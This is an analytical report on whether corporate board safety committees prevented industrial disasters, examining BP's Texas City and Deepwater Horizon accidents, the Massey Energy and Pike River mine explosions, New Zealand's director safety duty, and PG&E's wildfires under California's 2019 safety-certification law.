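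Part of the criticism concerns cost cutting. A former BP vice president for drilling described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets went up. His counterpart at the time of the accident, whose performance contract had no process safety goals, had targets to cut about 10 percent from the 2009 operating budget. BP's executives had made similar cuts at Texas City before the 2005 explosion, and the Baker Panel had since told BP that its management decisions did not effectively take process safety into account.

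BP had also designed better safety systems that it didn't use at Macondo. After Texas City it developed a company-wide operating management system, which set out how each site should control its risks, but BP did not have it in place in time for the planning and drilling of this well. Nor did BP apply its process for assessing major accident risks at Macondo. In May 2008 its drilling managers saw a plan to specify which safeguards BP would look after and which its contractors would, but BP never carried it out.

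BP's annual report for 2009 gave shareholders a much better impression of its safety record. Tony Hayward, then chief executive, wrote that the rate of recordable injuries had fallen by 20 percent in a year and that major incidents in refining had fallen by 90 percent since 2005. The CSB objected that readers could not tell how many major incidents there had been, and that the report contained no leading indicators of process safety. Hayward's refining figure may have been accurate even though many hazards at Texas City remained uncorrected.

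The CSB also found that when the well blew out, no non-executive director had a background in refinery operations and process safety, and none of those on the SEEAC had a professional background in offshore drilling. It called whether such directors would have made a difference "a legitimate question" and didn't claim to have the answer. An expert could have asked why drilling managers had cost goals but no process safety goals, but it is much harder to say whether the other directors would have done anything about it.

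Few other investigators looked at the board. Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* says that the 306-page report of the National Commission, the main federal inquiry into the spill, contains "barely a word" about the role of BP's board and senior management. The omission is odd because the commission emphasized safety culture, which directors influence by choosing the chief executive and approving how the company pays its managers.

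Transocean also had a board committee for health, safety and the environment. It met once in 2010, the year the company lost a rig and 11 people died, while the audit committee met 17 times. Transocean then paid executives bonuses for what it called its best year in safety performance, judged by injury rates and the potential severity of incidents. Those measures gave little indication of the risk of a blowout.

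### Whether the narrow remit is an excuse

Wilson can't be blamed for failing to report on a business that nobody had asked him to examine. The Baker Panel had not examined it either. The CSB asked for a review of BP's refineries because one had exploded, the panel wrote recommendations for refineries, and BP hired a refining expert to follow them up. Each step was reasonable, but together they left the board with independent information only about the business where the last disaster had happened.

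The board has less excuse, because it could have hired a second monitor for drilling or given Wilson colleagues who understood drilling. Bowman told Congress in 2007 that the panel wanted companies in refining, chemicals and other process industries to consider its recommendations carefully. BP's own drilling division had even more reason to learn from Texas City than an unrelated chemical company did.

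A drilling monitor could have found several of the problems well before April 2010. Reading managers' performance contracts would have revealed that they lacked process safety goals. A few interviews would probably have shown that the new management system was late in reaching some wells and that the plan for dividing up safeguards had stalled. An annual review can catch problems like these, but not a misread pressure test.

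BP might not have acted on the findings. At Texas City, where 15 people had died, it left many hazards uncorrected despite having a monitor, an auditor and a legal deadline. A wider remit for the monitor would have given the board a better chance of preventing the blowout, but the monitor could only advise, so directors would still have had to be willing to delay wells or spend more on them.

### Changes after the blowout

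Bob Dudley, who replaced Hayward as chief executive, created a Safety and Operational Risk division that reported directly to him. BP said the division would provide "independent oversight of operational decisions involving safety", in a statement carried by ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. The division was independent of the managers who ran wells and refineries but not of Dudley. If he had cut a budget too far, the division would have had to report the problem to him, so the board still needed a source of information outside management.

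Dudley also had BP review its pay rules so that they rewarded safe behavior. From its 2011 report onward, BP told shareholders much more about safety, including its operational risks and how it managed contractors. The CSB welcomed this.

The directors were also getting better information about refineries than before the Texas City explosion, though they may have begun receiving some of it before the blowout. By January 2013, BP had told the CSB that the SEEAC and senior managers were reviewing refinery indicators, including fires and explosions, leaks, overdue inspections and tests, progress with the new management system, and assessments of major accident risks. But the CSB relied on what BP reported, and a list of indicators is not evidence that anyone on the committee acted on them.

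The CSB's view of BP's board is unclear. Its Macondo report of April 2016 criticized "BP's resistance" to appointing a director with refinery experience. Five weeks later, the CSB closed its request for such a director, accepting BP's other measures as an adequate substitute. Some of those measures, including an outside refinery expert and closer monitoring by the SEEAC, closely resemble steps that had still left the board less effective than it might have been, according to the Macondo report. The CSB also cited new directors with relevant backgrounds, which may partly explain why its position changed.

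The refinery expert whom the CSB mentioned in closing the request checked BP's progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations. The expert also advised the SEEAC on how well the refining division was using the company's management system, including its risk assessments and safety culture. All of this work concerned refining, but so did the CSB's request, so its summary might not have mentioned an adviser on drilling even if BP had one.

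BP did change its decisions on pay, organization and spending, but these changes have more obvious causes than Wilson's advice or the SEEAC's work. Dudley created the new division and began the pay review after the worst accident in the company's recent history, and the $500 million for Texas City was a condition of a settlement with OSHA. The board may well have pushed for some of the changes, but the changes are not evidence that the monitoring arrangement worked.

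### Recent event counts and the Toledo fire

BP now publishes a count of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 process safety events, a measure its directors did not have in 2005. In its annual report for 2025, BP counted 27 of these events, down from 38 the year before. Tier 2 events are releases that are less serious than Tier 1.

The drop of 29 percent is encouraging. Oil and gas production only slipped from 2.4 to 2.3 million barrels a day, so a smaller business probably doesn't explain much of the drop, but chance could. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years and the events were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. A longer series would be more informative, but it would need adjusting for the plants that BP bought and sold, because selling a refinery with frequent leaks lowers a company's count without making the refinery any safer.

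BP's executive bonus formula also includes the number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, whereas in 2009 the head of drilling had no process safety goals in his contract. The formula gives managers a reason to prevent releases, but also to classify a borderline release as too small to count, so the SEEAC needs someone outside management to check how sites record releases.

Process safety figures can also mislead a board. In the year BP's count fell, four people died while working in its US retail business. MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records that passing vehicles killed two of them in separate incidents as they gave roadside assistance, and that BP then stopped offering this service next to moving traffic. A board that watched only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events would have missed these deaths, just as one that watched only injury rates missed the danger at Texas City. BP's pay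 committee deducted points for fatalities, but this lowered the bonus score only from 1.63 to 1.59 out of 2.

In 2022 a fire also killed workers at one of the refineries that Wilson had monitored, the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. It was one of the five that the Baker Panel had examined. In 2007 the panel found that BP had failed to establish a trusting and open environment at Toledo, Whiting and Texas City. According to Bowman, the panel thought the safety culture was improving at Whiting and Texas City but reported no improvement at Toledo.

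The Toledo fire came fifteen years after the panel's review, too late to blame on what the panel saw, and one fire can't show whether Wilson's work had made the refinery safer than it would otherwise have been. But the lessons of 2005 evidently still needed repeating. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) quotes the agency's report on the Toledo fire, in which it wrote that accidents like Texas City should be "part of the basic knowledge of everyone across the chemical industry".

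BP's directors received more and better information about process safety after 2007, but too little about drilling before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The decisions BP changed and its later accidents don't show whether the monitor and the committee made its plants safer.

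## Massey Energy and Pike River: two mines that already had board safety committees

BP's board had a safety committee, an outside monitor and quarterly statistics, so it is hard to say what the committee achieved by itself. Massey Energy, an American coal company, and Pike River Coal in New Zealand come closer to a test of what a committee can do alone. Each had a board safety committee in 2010, when an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Massey's directors knew that inspectors kept citing the company for safety violations but left the chief executive in charge. Pike River's chairman said afterward that he had not known about some of the worst dangers in the mine.

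### How Massey's committee got its duties

Don Blankenship ran Massey from 2000 and believed he understood miners' safety better than federal inspectors did. In October 2005 he told the superintendents of Massey's underground mines to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". His examples included building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. A week later he wrote that readers had misunderstood him and that safety was not secondary. In January 2006 a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners, and the company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over it. Strine (2011) concluded in the Delaware Court of Chancery ruling *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* that employees could reasonably think they should not question putting profits before safety if they wanted to get ahead at Massey.

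Shareholders tried to change this through the courts. One suit, begun in 2002, ended in 2005 with governance reforms. In July 2007 the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, a Massey shareholder that compensates people harmed by asbestos, sued the directors and several executives. It alleged that they had failed to make sure Massey obeyed environmental and mine safety laws. The trust sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to Massey.

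The two sides settled in May 2008, and a West Virginia court approved the terms in June. The settlement included these requirements:

- The board's safety committee had to report to the full board every quarter on whether Massey was complying with mine safety law.
- The committee was to recommend numerical goals for reducing safety incidents.
- Massey had to create two new vice presidencies, one for safety practices and one for environmental practices, according to Motley Rice (2008), the trust's law firm.
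- The board had to publish an annual report to shareholders that covered compliance with worker safety law.

The reforms were to last five years. In *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust v. Don L. Blankenship* (2013), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia quotes the shareholders, who said the reforms were meant to carry compliance information from the mines to the board and then to shareholders. The lower court kept the power to enforce the agreement. On paper, the agreement was stronger than the CSB's request to BP, which BP could refuse.

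According to Strine, the settlement made Massey create the committee. CtW Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2010), a letter urging shareholders to vote against three directors, instead dates the committee to about February 2006, just after the Aracoma fire, when the board added safety to the work of an existing policy committee. By that account, the settlement only expanded the committee's duties. Either way, the Safety, Environmental and Public Policy Committee had its full duties for almost two years before the explosion.

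In return, the directors got a release from all such claims about their conduct up to May 20, 2008. Another shareholder, Vernon Mercier, objected that the settlement served to protect Blankenship and the directors from liability, and he continued his own suit. Faber (2009) dismissed it in *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al*. Because the release covered the Aracoma fire and everything else before the settlement, Mercier could rely on only two later events, a miner's fatal injury and a $2,250 fine connected with another death. Judge Faber held that these did not amount to the sustained failure of oversight that an oversight claim requires.

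That was on September 30, 2009, six months before the explosion. The settlement gave the board more safety work but also removed much of the evidence shareholders could have used against directors who did that work badly.

### The committee's members

Almost all of Massey's directors sat on the board's safety committee. Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2010), issued eleven days after the explosion, lists nine directors. Seven were full members of the committee, and the lead independent director, Admiral Bobby Inman, belonged to it because of his position. Only Blankenship was not on it. So the problem at Massey can't have been that a few directors learned about safety and failed to tell the rest.

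The committee also had members who knew mining. Stanley Suboleski had a doctorate in mining engineering, had been Massey's interim chief operating officer, and had sat on the federal commission that hears mine safety disputes. The committee's chairman, James Crawford, had run another coal company for fifteen years. Massey thus had the kind of director the CSB had wanted BP to appoint, one with professional experience of the hazard.

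But Suboleski also did paid consulting work for Massey. CtW put his 2008 fees at $57,915, yet the board still considered him independent. A former executive who still works for the company may understand a ventilation plan but be reluctant to tell the chief executive that it is failing. Another committee member, Baxter Phillips, was Massey's president and worked for Blankenship. His presence would have made it awkward for the committee to discuss whether Blankenship was the problem.

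Some other members had less safety expertise. The proxy statement credits Richard Gabrys, a retired accountant, with "extensive safety and public policy expertise". As evidence, it cites his service on the boards of an art museum, a chamber of commerce and a group that promotes safer streets in Detroit.

### The explosion at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years. According to Strine's summary of their findings, investigators commissioned by the state's governor blamed the failure of three basic protections.

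Coal gives off methane, and the ventilation system did not move enough air to keep it from building up. Miners are also supposed to spread rock dust (crushed limestone) over a mine's surfaces so that coal dust is less likely to ignite. The investigators thought a mine this size could justify a two-person crew doing nothing else on at least two shifts a day. Upper Big Branch had one two-person crew, which did the job part-time, with faulty equipment and no set schedule. Massey had also not properly maintained the water sprays on the mining machines, which should put out small flames before they spread.

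Miners complained to senior officials about the ventilation in the months before the explosion, and the officials told them not to worry about it. Three months before the explosion, a federal inspector learned that a foreman had reported a ventilation fault and that his supervisor had also told him not to worry. CtW, citing The Washington Post, adds that the air in an intake passage was flowing the wrong way and that executives of the Massey subsidiary running the mine had told a foreman to disregard the problem.

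Miners had reason to be careful about going over their managers' heads. In 2007 a jury awarded $2 million to a former Massey safety inspector who said the company had fired him for reporting violations to the government.

### What the board knew

Massey's directors depended less on internal reports than BP's had, because the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), was issuing the company thousands of citations a year.

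CtW calculated that MSHA's citations and orders against Massey rose from 4,698 in 2005 to 10,653 in 2009. Over the same years, Massey's coal production fell by 10 percent and the average number of citations at an American mine rose by 18 percent. At Upper Big Branch in 2009, inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders, which require the operator to take miners out of the affected area, for repeated serious violations that Massey knew about or should have known about. That rate was nearly 19 times the national average.

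CtW's letter is not a neutral source, because CtW worked with union pension funds and Massey, a mostly non-union company, had fought the miners' union for decades. But the counts in the letter come from MSHA, and Strine uses the same total for 2009.

Massey blamed bias at the regulator. Blankenship believed that people with union ties had taken over MSHA and were targeting non-union mines, and Inman broadly agreed. Inspectors may well have been stricter with Massey than with its competitors, but that would not explain the dust. After the explosion, MSHA tested 1,803 dust samples from Upper Big Branch, and 79 percent failed the federal standard. The governor's investigators, who did not work for MSHA, also found the rock dusting inadequate.

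Strine accepted that the board had acted to comply with the settlement. Massey started a Hazard Elimination Program, for example, to find and deal with problem areas. The *Definitive Additional Materials* that Massey sent to shareholders in 2010 describe a committee of top managers, led by the chief operating officer, that reviewed new violations every week and could discipline employees. But citations kept rising, and Strine noted that the board aimed none of its efforts at Blankenship, even though he made both large and small decisions about how individual mines complied with the rules.

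An earlier episode at the same mine suggests that Massey could have done better. In December 2007, MSHA warned Upper Big Branch that it might have a pattern of violations, a finding that would have brought much tougher enforcement. According to CtW, the mine quickly cut its violation rate by more than 30 percent and avoided it. In 2009, the board committee's first full year with its new duties, citations at the mine were 160 percent higher than in 2008. The regulator's threat evidently mattered more to the mine's managers than anything the committee did.

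### The wrong measure again

The board also paid Blankenship for safety in a year when violations reached a record. Part of his 2009 bonus depended on the rate of injuries that caused workers to miss work. He would receive $45,000 if the rate did not rise and the maximum, $225,000, if it fell by 2 percent. Massey reported a reduction of 13.9 percent, so he got the maximum. The number of safety violations did not affect his bonus.

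Massey, like BP before it, made the mistake of judging safety by its injury rate. The settlement required an annual report that covered compliance, which should have given Massey's shareholders a better measure. CtW found that the 2009 report discussed the injury rate but included almost nothing about violations. After the explosion, Massey still told shareholders that it had beaten the industry average for time lost to accidents in 17 of the previous 19 years.

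The missing figures in the 2009 report were a breach that any director could have spotted by comparing two documents. A director didn't need to know about mining to see that a compliance report had to include violations.

### The board and the chief executive

Strine called Blankenship a "dominant CEO", and one of Blankenship's closest subordinates described his style as autocratic. Two directors nominated by a hedge fund resigned in June 2007 after a year on the board. In their resignation letter, which CtW quotes, they criticized the board's "unwillingness to confront" poor risk management and its insistence on keeping Blankenship.

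The board still had the power to remove Blankenship. Most of its members were independent directors, and in the autumn of 2010 they showed that they could act without him. Inman had defended Blankenship after the explosion because he believed an organization should not change its leader in the middle of a crisis. But Blankenship kept attacking MSHA in public, and Inman and other independent directors came to think that he should go. Inman privately told Alpha Natural Resources, a competitor with a better safety reputation, that the board was open to a sale whatever Blankenship said. In October the independent directors set up a committee to consider offers and excluded Blankenship from it, and he was gone by the end of the year.

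The directors did this when Massey's share price had fallen and its reputation was hurting its prospects. They hadn't done it after the Aracoma fire, the guilty plea or the 10,653 citations. A safety committee gave them a regular occasion to discuss whether Blankenship was running the mines safely, but no new reason to remove a chief executive they supported.

Shareholders had little effect either. Three members of the safety committee, Gabrys, Phillips and Dan Moore, came up for re-election six weeks after the explosion. According to James (2010), the main firms that advise institutional investors on voting recommended opposing them. Schmidt reported in *US miners re-elect board members* that all three kept their seats.

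### No court decided whether the directors were to blame

The Manville trust went back to court eleven days after the explosion. It asked the judge to hold the directors and executives in contempt for failing to carry out the 2008 settlement. Shareholders also brought new oversight claims in Delaware and West Virginia.

Alpha then agreed to buy Massey. The shareholders asked Strine to block the sale, partly because it would pass their claims against the directors to Alpha, which might never pursue them. He refused on May 31, 2011. The law firm Morris James (2011) interpreted his opinion as finding that the shareholders had probably stated an oversight claim. Strine was describing what a trial would likely find, not ruling against the directors, and he pointed out how hard it would be to prove that independent directors had acted in bad faith.

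The sale went through the next day. The West Virginia courts dismissed the contempt petitions because the shareholders no longer owned Massey stock, without deciding whether the board had broken the agreement. The Delaware Court of Chancery later dismissed the claims in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* for much the same reason. Alpha had meanwhile replaced Massey's safety rules with its own, which ended the 2008 reforms two years early.

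Justice Robin Davis of West Virginia, dissenting in *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust v. Don L. Blankenship* (Davis, 2013), accused the directors and officers of "apathetic indifference" to the settlement. But she had no trial evidence on what the committee did. Strine's more moderate version, in which the board took some steps but avoided the one that mattered, is better supported.

Prosecutors and regulators achieved more than the shareholders could. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety laws, and he was sentenced to one year in prison, according to Mining Weekly's *Massey investor suit tossed as Blankenship nears freedom*. Alpha's 2011 settlement with federal authorities included $80 million for safety improvements, according to the law firm Robbins Geller. As at BP's Texas City refinery, a government settlement produced a large commitment to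 safety spending, and no evidence connects that commitment to the board committee.

### Pike River

On November 19, 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River mine on New Zealand's South Island and killed 29 men. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy found in its *Commission's Report* that the company had started producing coal before it had finished the systems needed to do so safely. The mine's ventilation and methane drainage were inadequate.

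The company was in a hurry because it was in financial trouble. Development costs had escalated, and the chief executive resigned two months before the explosion. Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, a summary of the inquiry, quotes the commission's view that the company lost sight of safety as its "drive for production intensified". The commission concluded that mining should have stopped until managers could control the risks. Stopping would have been very expensive for a company that needed to sell coal, and realistically only the board or the chief executive could have ordered it.

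Pike River's board had committees for audit, pay, and health, safety and environment. But the Royal Commission found that apparently none of the directors had worked in underground coal mining. The chairman, John Dow, had made his career in metal mining, where methane is usually less of a danger. Raymond Meyer was a mechanical engineer. Two directors represented Indian shareholders that made coke, a fuel produced from coal. A shareholder reading the directors' biographies might have thought them well qualified, because they knew about engineering, mining finance or the uses of coal.

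For months before the explosion, workers at Pike River and the mine's deputies, who supervise work and check conditions underground, had been reporting too much methane. In the last 48 days there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels, according to RNZ (2012), New Zealand's public broadcaster.

Barrett reports in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* that Dow told the inquiry he had not known that methane had frequently gone above 5 percent or that workers had bypassed safety devices. Dow had expected managers to raise such things at their monthly meetings with the board, and he accepted that the reporting system had failed.

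The chairman had an obvious interest in saying that nobody told him, but there is other evidence that managers reassured the board. Four days before the explosion, the mine manager told directors that methane was more a daily nuisance than a significant problem.

Even so, the word "daily" should have worried them. A director who had worked in a coal mine would have wanted to know how much gas there was, how often it reached 5 percent, and what the crews did when it did. The commission held the directors responsible for not asking. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the commission as saying that they had "paid insufficient attention to health and safety".

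### Where the warnings stopped

In both mines, workers underground could see the ventilation failing and were the first to warn about it, but managers close to them downplayed the problem.

At Pike River this was enough to keep the warnings from the board. The directors could not rely on the Department of Labour, which the commission found lacked the focus and capacity to judge whether Pike was managing its risks. They had no other source of information, but they could easily have created one by asking management for every methane reading above 5 percent or a list of safety devices out of use. Either would have fit on a page of the monthly papers. If they doubted management's figures, they could have read the deputies' reports or talked to deputies without managers present. An independent monitor of the kind the Baker Panel designed for BP would probably have found the gas reports within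 days.

At Upper Big Branch, the managers' reassurances mattered less because inspectors had put the warnings on the public record. Massey's directors already had enough information to act, though they could have asked for more detail. They could have closed parts of the mine until the rock dust passed its tests, cut Blankenship's bonus for violations, or dismissed him. An independent monitor would mostly have repeated what MSHA was telling them.

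Massey's directors had the figures and an expert and still put off an unwelcome decision. More information might not have been enough at Pike River either. If the directors there had seen the readings, they would still have had to stop production at a company that was short of money.

Massey Energy and Pike River show that a board can have a safety committee and still be unaware of dangers or fail to act on them. But both companies are famous because their mines exploded, so they can't show how many other mining companies had safety committees that worked.

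### New Zealand puts the duty on every director

The political response in New Zealand went much further than adding a committee. The prime minister apologized to the families, and a minister resigned. Callaghan's *Disaster at Pike River*, a teaching case for public servants, reports that the inquiry made 16 recommendations, the first of which was a new government agency devoted to workplace health and safety. The government set up the agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, in 2013.

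Parliament then passed the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Section 44 applies to every "officer" of a business, a term that covers all company directors as well as chief executives. Officers must exercise due diligence to make sure that the business meets its own safety duties. The section lists six things that this includes, and an officer must take reasonable steps to do each of them:

1. Learn about workplace health and safety, and keep that knowledge up to date.
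2. Understand what the business does and the hazards that come with it.
3. Make sure that the business has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to eliminate or reduce risks.
4. Make sure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents, hazards and risks, and for responding in time.
5. Make sure that it has, and follows, processes for meeting its legal duties.
6. Verify that the resources and processes in the previous three items exist and that people are using them.

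The sixth item is the most direct response to Pike River. It requires a chairman to check that the reporting works, rather than rely on managers to tell him when something is wrong. The second item makes it harder for a director to excuse himself by saying he came from another industry, although it requires him to understand the hazards only in general terms.

Massey's directors would have met parts of this list more easily, because they had a committee, quarterly reports, a mining engineer and a program for eliminating hazards. Their weak point would have been the fourth item, which requires a process for responding promptly to information about risks as well as receiving it. Section 44 therefore covers the failure at Massey as well as the one at Pike River, if a prosecutor can prove it.

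The law requires officers to do what a reasonable officer would do in the same circumstances, given the kind of business and their position in it. A retired banker on the board doesn't have to know as much as the chief executive. This is fair, but it leaves room for a director to do rather little, especially if courts have seldom had to decide what is reasonable for someone who attends a dozen meetings a year.

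### Enforcement and reform

The best-known prosecution under section 44 was that of Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, who was working on a ship at the port. Maritime New Zealand, the regulator for ports and shipping, prosecuted both the company and Gibson. In November 2024 the Auckland District Court convicted Gibson of failing in his duty as an officer, finding that he had not done enough to make sure the port kept workers clear of operating cranes. He was later fined NZ$130,000.

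The conviction matters because Gibson ran a large organization with its own safety staff and procedures, and he was not at the ship. A written rule about keeping clear of cranes did not protect him when the company wasn't checking that people followed it. But he worked at the port full-time and had the authority to change how it operated, so the judgment is a weaker guide to what a court would expect from a non-executive director such as Dow, who depended on managers for nearly everything he knew about the mine.

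Directors have complained that the duty draws them into managers' work. In 2025 the government proposed reforms that included a clearer line between governing a business and running its safety from day to day. There is a reasonable case for this, since a board that spends its time on routine hazards may have less left for the few that could kill many people. But methane readings are hard to place on either side of that line. Mine managers deal with gas every day, while Pike River's directors needed the readings to know whether the mine should be open at all. A law that let them leave the subject to managers would excuse their mistake.

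It is also hard to tell whether section 44 has made work safer. New Zealand replaced its regulator, rewrote its mining rules and gave directors a personal duty within a few years, so a fall in deaths could have come from any of these changes. Board papers from before and after 2015 would be better evidence if they showed directors asking for different information and stopping work they would once have let continue.

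## PG&E: a board safety committee required by state law

New Zealand responded to Pike River by giving every director a legal duty. California instead passed a law in 2019 on board safety committees. An electric utility there needs a safety committee with experienced members to get a yearly certificate that makes it easier to pass wildfire costs on to others.

State lawmakers required a board safety committee after deadly fires started by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. PG&E's board had already had one for more than seven years.

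### San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch PG&E gas pipeline ruptured under a street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed 8 people, injured 66 and destroyed 38 homes. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, appointed an expert panel, which blamed PG&E's "dysfunctional culture". In 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 a judge put the company on probation and ordered an independent monitor.

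The CPUC also hired NorthStar Consulting Group to find out whether PG&E's management and board put safety first. NorthStar read the board's minutes, interviewed 11 directors and sat in on committee meetings, so its report, *Assessment of Pacific Gas and Electric Corporation* (2017), gives more information about a board than most inquiries can.

PG&E's directors had heard warnings about gas safety before the explosion, but these concerned neighborhood pipes, not the large transmission line that burst. Employees raised problems at the 2007 shareholders' meeting. In 2008 the board's audit committee, which then handled safety, asked management to compare PG&E with other utilities. Management answered six months later that the companies were too different to draw any conclusion.

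The board formed a Nuclear, Operations and Safety Committee in December 2011. NorthStar thought the committee had made managers pay more attention to safety, and the other directors usually came to its meetings. The board also approved spending on a pipeline safety program before it knew whether the CPUC would let PG&E recover the money from customers. This decision favored safety, but the board might have made it without a committee because a PG&E pipeline had just killed eight people.

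The board was slower to change its members. Eight of the ten independent directors from 2010 were still serving at the end of 2016. Soon after the explosion, one director pointed out that nobody on the board had experience with gas pipelines. In early 2011 the board considered a candidate who had worked with high-pressure gas, but its skills checklist recorded this only as experience in the "energy/utility industry", and the board did not appoint him. Three people from the utility industry joined between 2012 and 2015. The next new director, in 2016, ran a private equity firm that bought oil and gas properties.

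PG&E's 2016 notice to shareholders listed 18 kinds of experience that its directors had, none of which was safety. NorthStar Consulting Group concluded that the board's safety expertise "remains limited" and recommended adding independent directors who had it, perhaps from another industry such as aviation. It also found that directors saw their job as approving management's safety programs rather than leading the effort. PG&E had dozens of safety programs but no overall plan.

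PG&E's gas business had changed more than its electric business, and its next disaster was electrical. Similarly, BP concentrated on refineries after Texas City, and its next disaster was at an oil well.

### What PG&E had done before the Camp Fire

In September 2017, under a settlement with shareholders, PG&E replaced the committee with a stronger one, the Safety and Nuclear Oversight Committee. All its members had to be independent. It would meet at least six times a year, and it could hire its own advisers at PG&E's expense and demand reports from any senior manager. Any delay by a manager in providing a report had to be recorded in the minutes. Few boards in the other cases gave a safety committee such clear rights to information.

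PG&E accepted all 61 of NorthStar's recommendations in January 2018 and promised to finish most of them that year. It also defended its existing directors. At a hearing in April, its witness spoke of their "significant safety expertise" and discussed three of them, Fred Fowler, Richard Kelly and Anne Shen Smith. When pressed, the witness could not describe their safety training or experience.

In *Decision Ordering Pacific Gas and Electric Company to Implement the Recommendations*, administrative law judge Allen (2018) wrote that PG&E appeared to have overstated the expertise of several directors. He worried that the company was only trying to "check the boxes". A badly prepared witness may have been part of the problem, since Smith had been vice president for environment and safety at another gas utility. Still, if the company could not explain what its directors knew about safety, it probably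 had not chosen them mainly for that knowledge.

Allen's proposed decision gave PG&E until July 1, 2019, to carry out the recommendations. The CPUC adopted the decision on November 29, 2018, a year and a half after NorthStar's report and three weeks after the Camp Fire began.

On November 8 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower that was almost a century old. The live wire it held came loose, and sparks set fire to dry vegetation below. The Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

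So when the fire started, PG&E had a committee with wide powers and a long list of accepted recommendations, but no order to carry them out. The board must have known about the general danger, because its finance committee had reviewed wildfire as one of the company's largest risks even before San Bruno. The directors needed details, such as the age of the towers in the most fire-prone areas and how closely anyone had inspected the hooks. A director who had run a transmission system might have asked for them, though PG&E had so many towers that even a good summary could have missed this line.

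NorthStar's next review, released in March 2019, found "significant improvements" in PG&E's safety culture since 2017, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. ABC7 News' *PG&E defends new board at public hearing* reports that the review also found PG&E still reacted to problems and had no single safety strategy. PG&E's safety culture had evidently improved by NorthStar's measures even as a hook was wearing through.

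### What the 2019 law requires

California courts can make a utility pay for a fire its equipment starts even if the utility was not negligent. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims it could not pay. The legislature feared that other utilities would also file for bankruptcy, which would hurt customers and fire victims.

Assembly Bill 1054, signed in July 2019, created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, paid for by utilities and their customers. The fund pays large claims quickly, and the CPUC later decides whether the utility acted reasonably. If the utility did not, its shareholders must repay the fund.

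A valid certificate helps a utility in two ways. The CPUC presumes that the utility acted reasonably unless someone raises "serious doubt", in which case the utility has to prove it. If the CPUC rules against the utility, the law normally limits what shareholders must repay. Without a certificate, the utility has the burden of proof from the start and the repayment has no limit. For a big fire the difference could be worth billions of dollars, so the law gives companies a much stronger reason to have a safety committee than BP had to keep its voluntary monitor.

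Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8389* gives the current conditions. The utility has to document seven things:

1. It has an approved plan for reducing wildfire risk.
2. It has agreed to carry out the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessments.
3. It has a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience".
4. Its bonuses for executives promote safety, and the regulator has approved them.
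5. Someone at board level reports on safety to the state's regulators.
6. New executive contracts strictly limit guaranteed cash and tie most pay to performance.
7. It is carrying out its wildfire plan, and it reports every quarter on its progress and on what the board committee recommended.

If a utility documents all seven, the state must issue the certificate, usually within 90 days. The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid after that while the state considers a renewal request.

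### Who counts as experienced

The law does not define "relevant safety experience". PG&E's first application shows how easy the test was to meet.

Michael Lewis, PG&E's head of electric operations, applied on August 2, 2019. The company had replaced most of its directors that spring, and some of the new directors plainly qualified. Cheryl Campbell, who chaired the safety committee, had run the utility Xcel Energy's gas business in eight states. Frederick Buckman had a doctorate in nuclear engineering and had been chief executive of two utilities.

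The case for Jeffrey Bleich, a lawyer and former ambassador to Australia, was weaker. Lewis (2019), in *Request for Initial Safety Certification Pursuant to P.U.C. § 8389*, cited his training as his law firm's emergency coordinator, his work on student safety at California State University, and lawsuits he handled over fires in heating systems. All of this involved safety, but none of it would have taught him to judge whether a power line was likely to start a fire. Fowler, one of the three directors whose expertise the judge had questioned, was also on the committee.

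The CPUC approved the application three weeks after receiving it. The letter, CPUC's *Initial Safety Certification* (2019), says that staff had confirmed the information was factual and that PG&E met the requirements. It does not discuss any director's experience. It mentions that the federal court's monitor had just found numerous problems with how PG&E inspected trees near its lines and kept records of the work. The CPUC promised to watch PG&E's response, but because the law required only documents, the findings did not prevent certification.

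When PG&E got its next certificate in January 2021, an official said the company had met the "minimum requirements", Utility Dive (2021) reported. The state has since made a new agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, responsible for issuing certificates. Energy Safety (2024) said that a certificate does not mean a utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires.

The law currently lets a utility fill the committee with people who had some contact with safety work during a long career. The state could easily tighten the rule by requiring at least one member to have managed an electric grid in a fire-prone area, and by publishing its reasons for accepting that person.

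### The bankruptcy conditions

PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, to use the wildfire fund, and it needed the CPUC to approve its plan and governance. This gave the CPUC more power over the board than a regulator normally has.

It approved the plan in May with conditions. Only three of the 14 directors would stay, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). Courthouse News reported that half the board had to live in California, which might make directors more accountable to customers but would not improve their knowledge of power lines. PG&E's safety and risk chiefs got larger roles. The safety committee got new members in July, and PG&E's *Advice 5984-E* (2020) says the committee's charter now covered the wildfire plan and the practice of cutting off power in dangerous weather.

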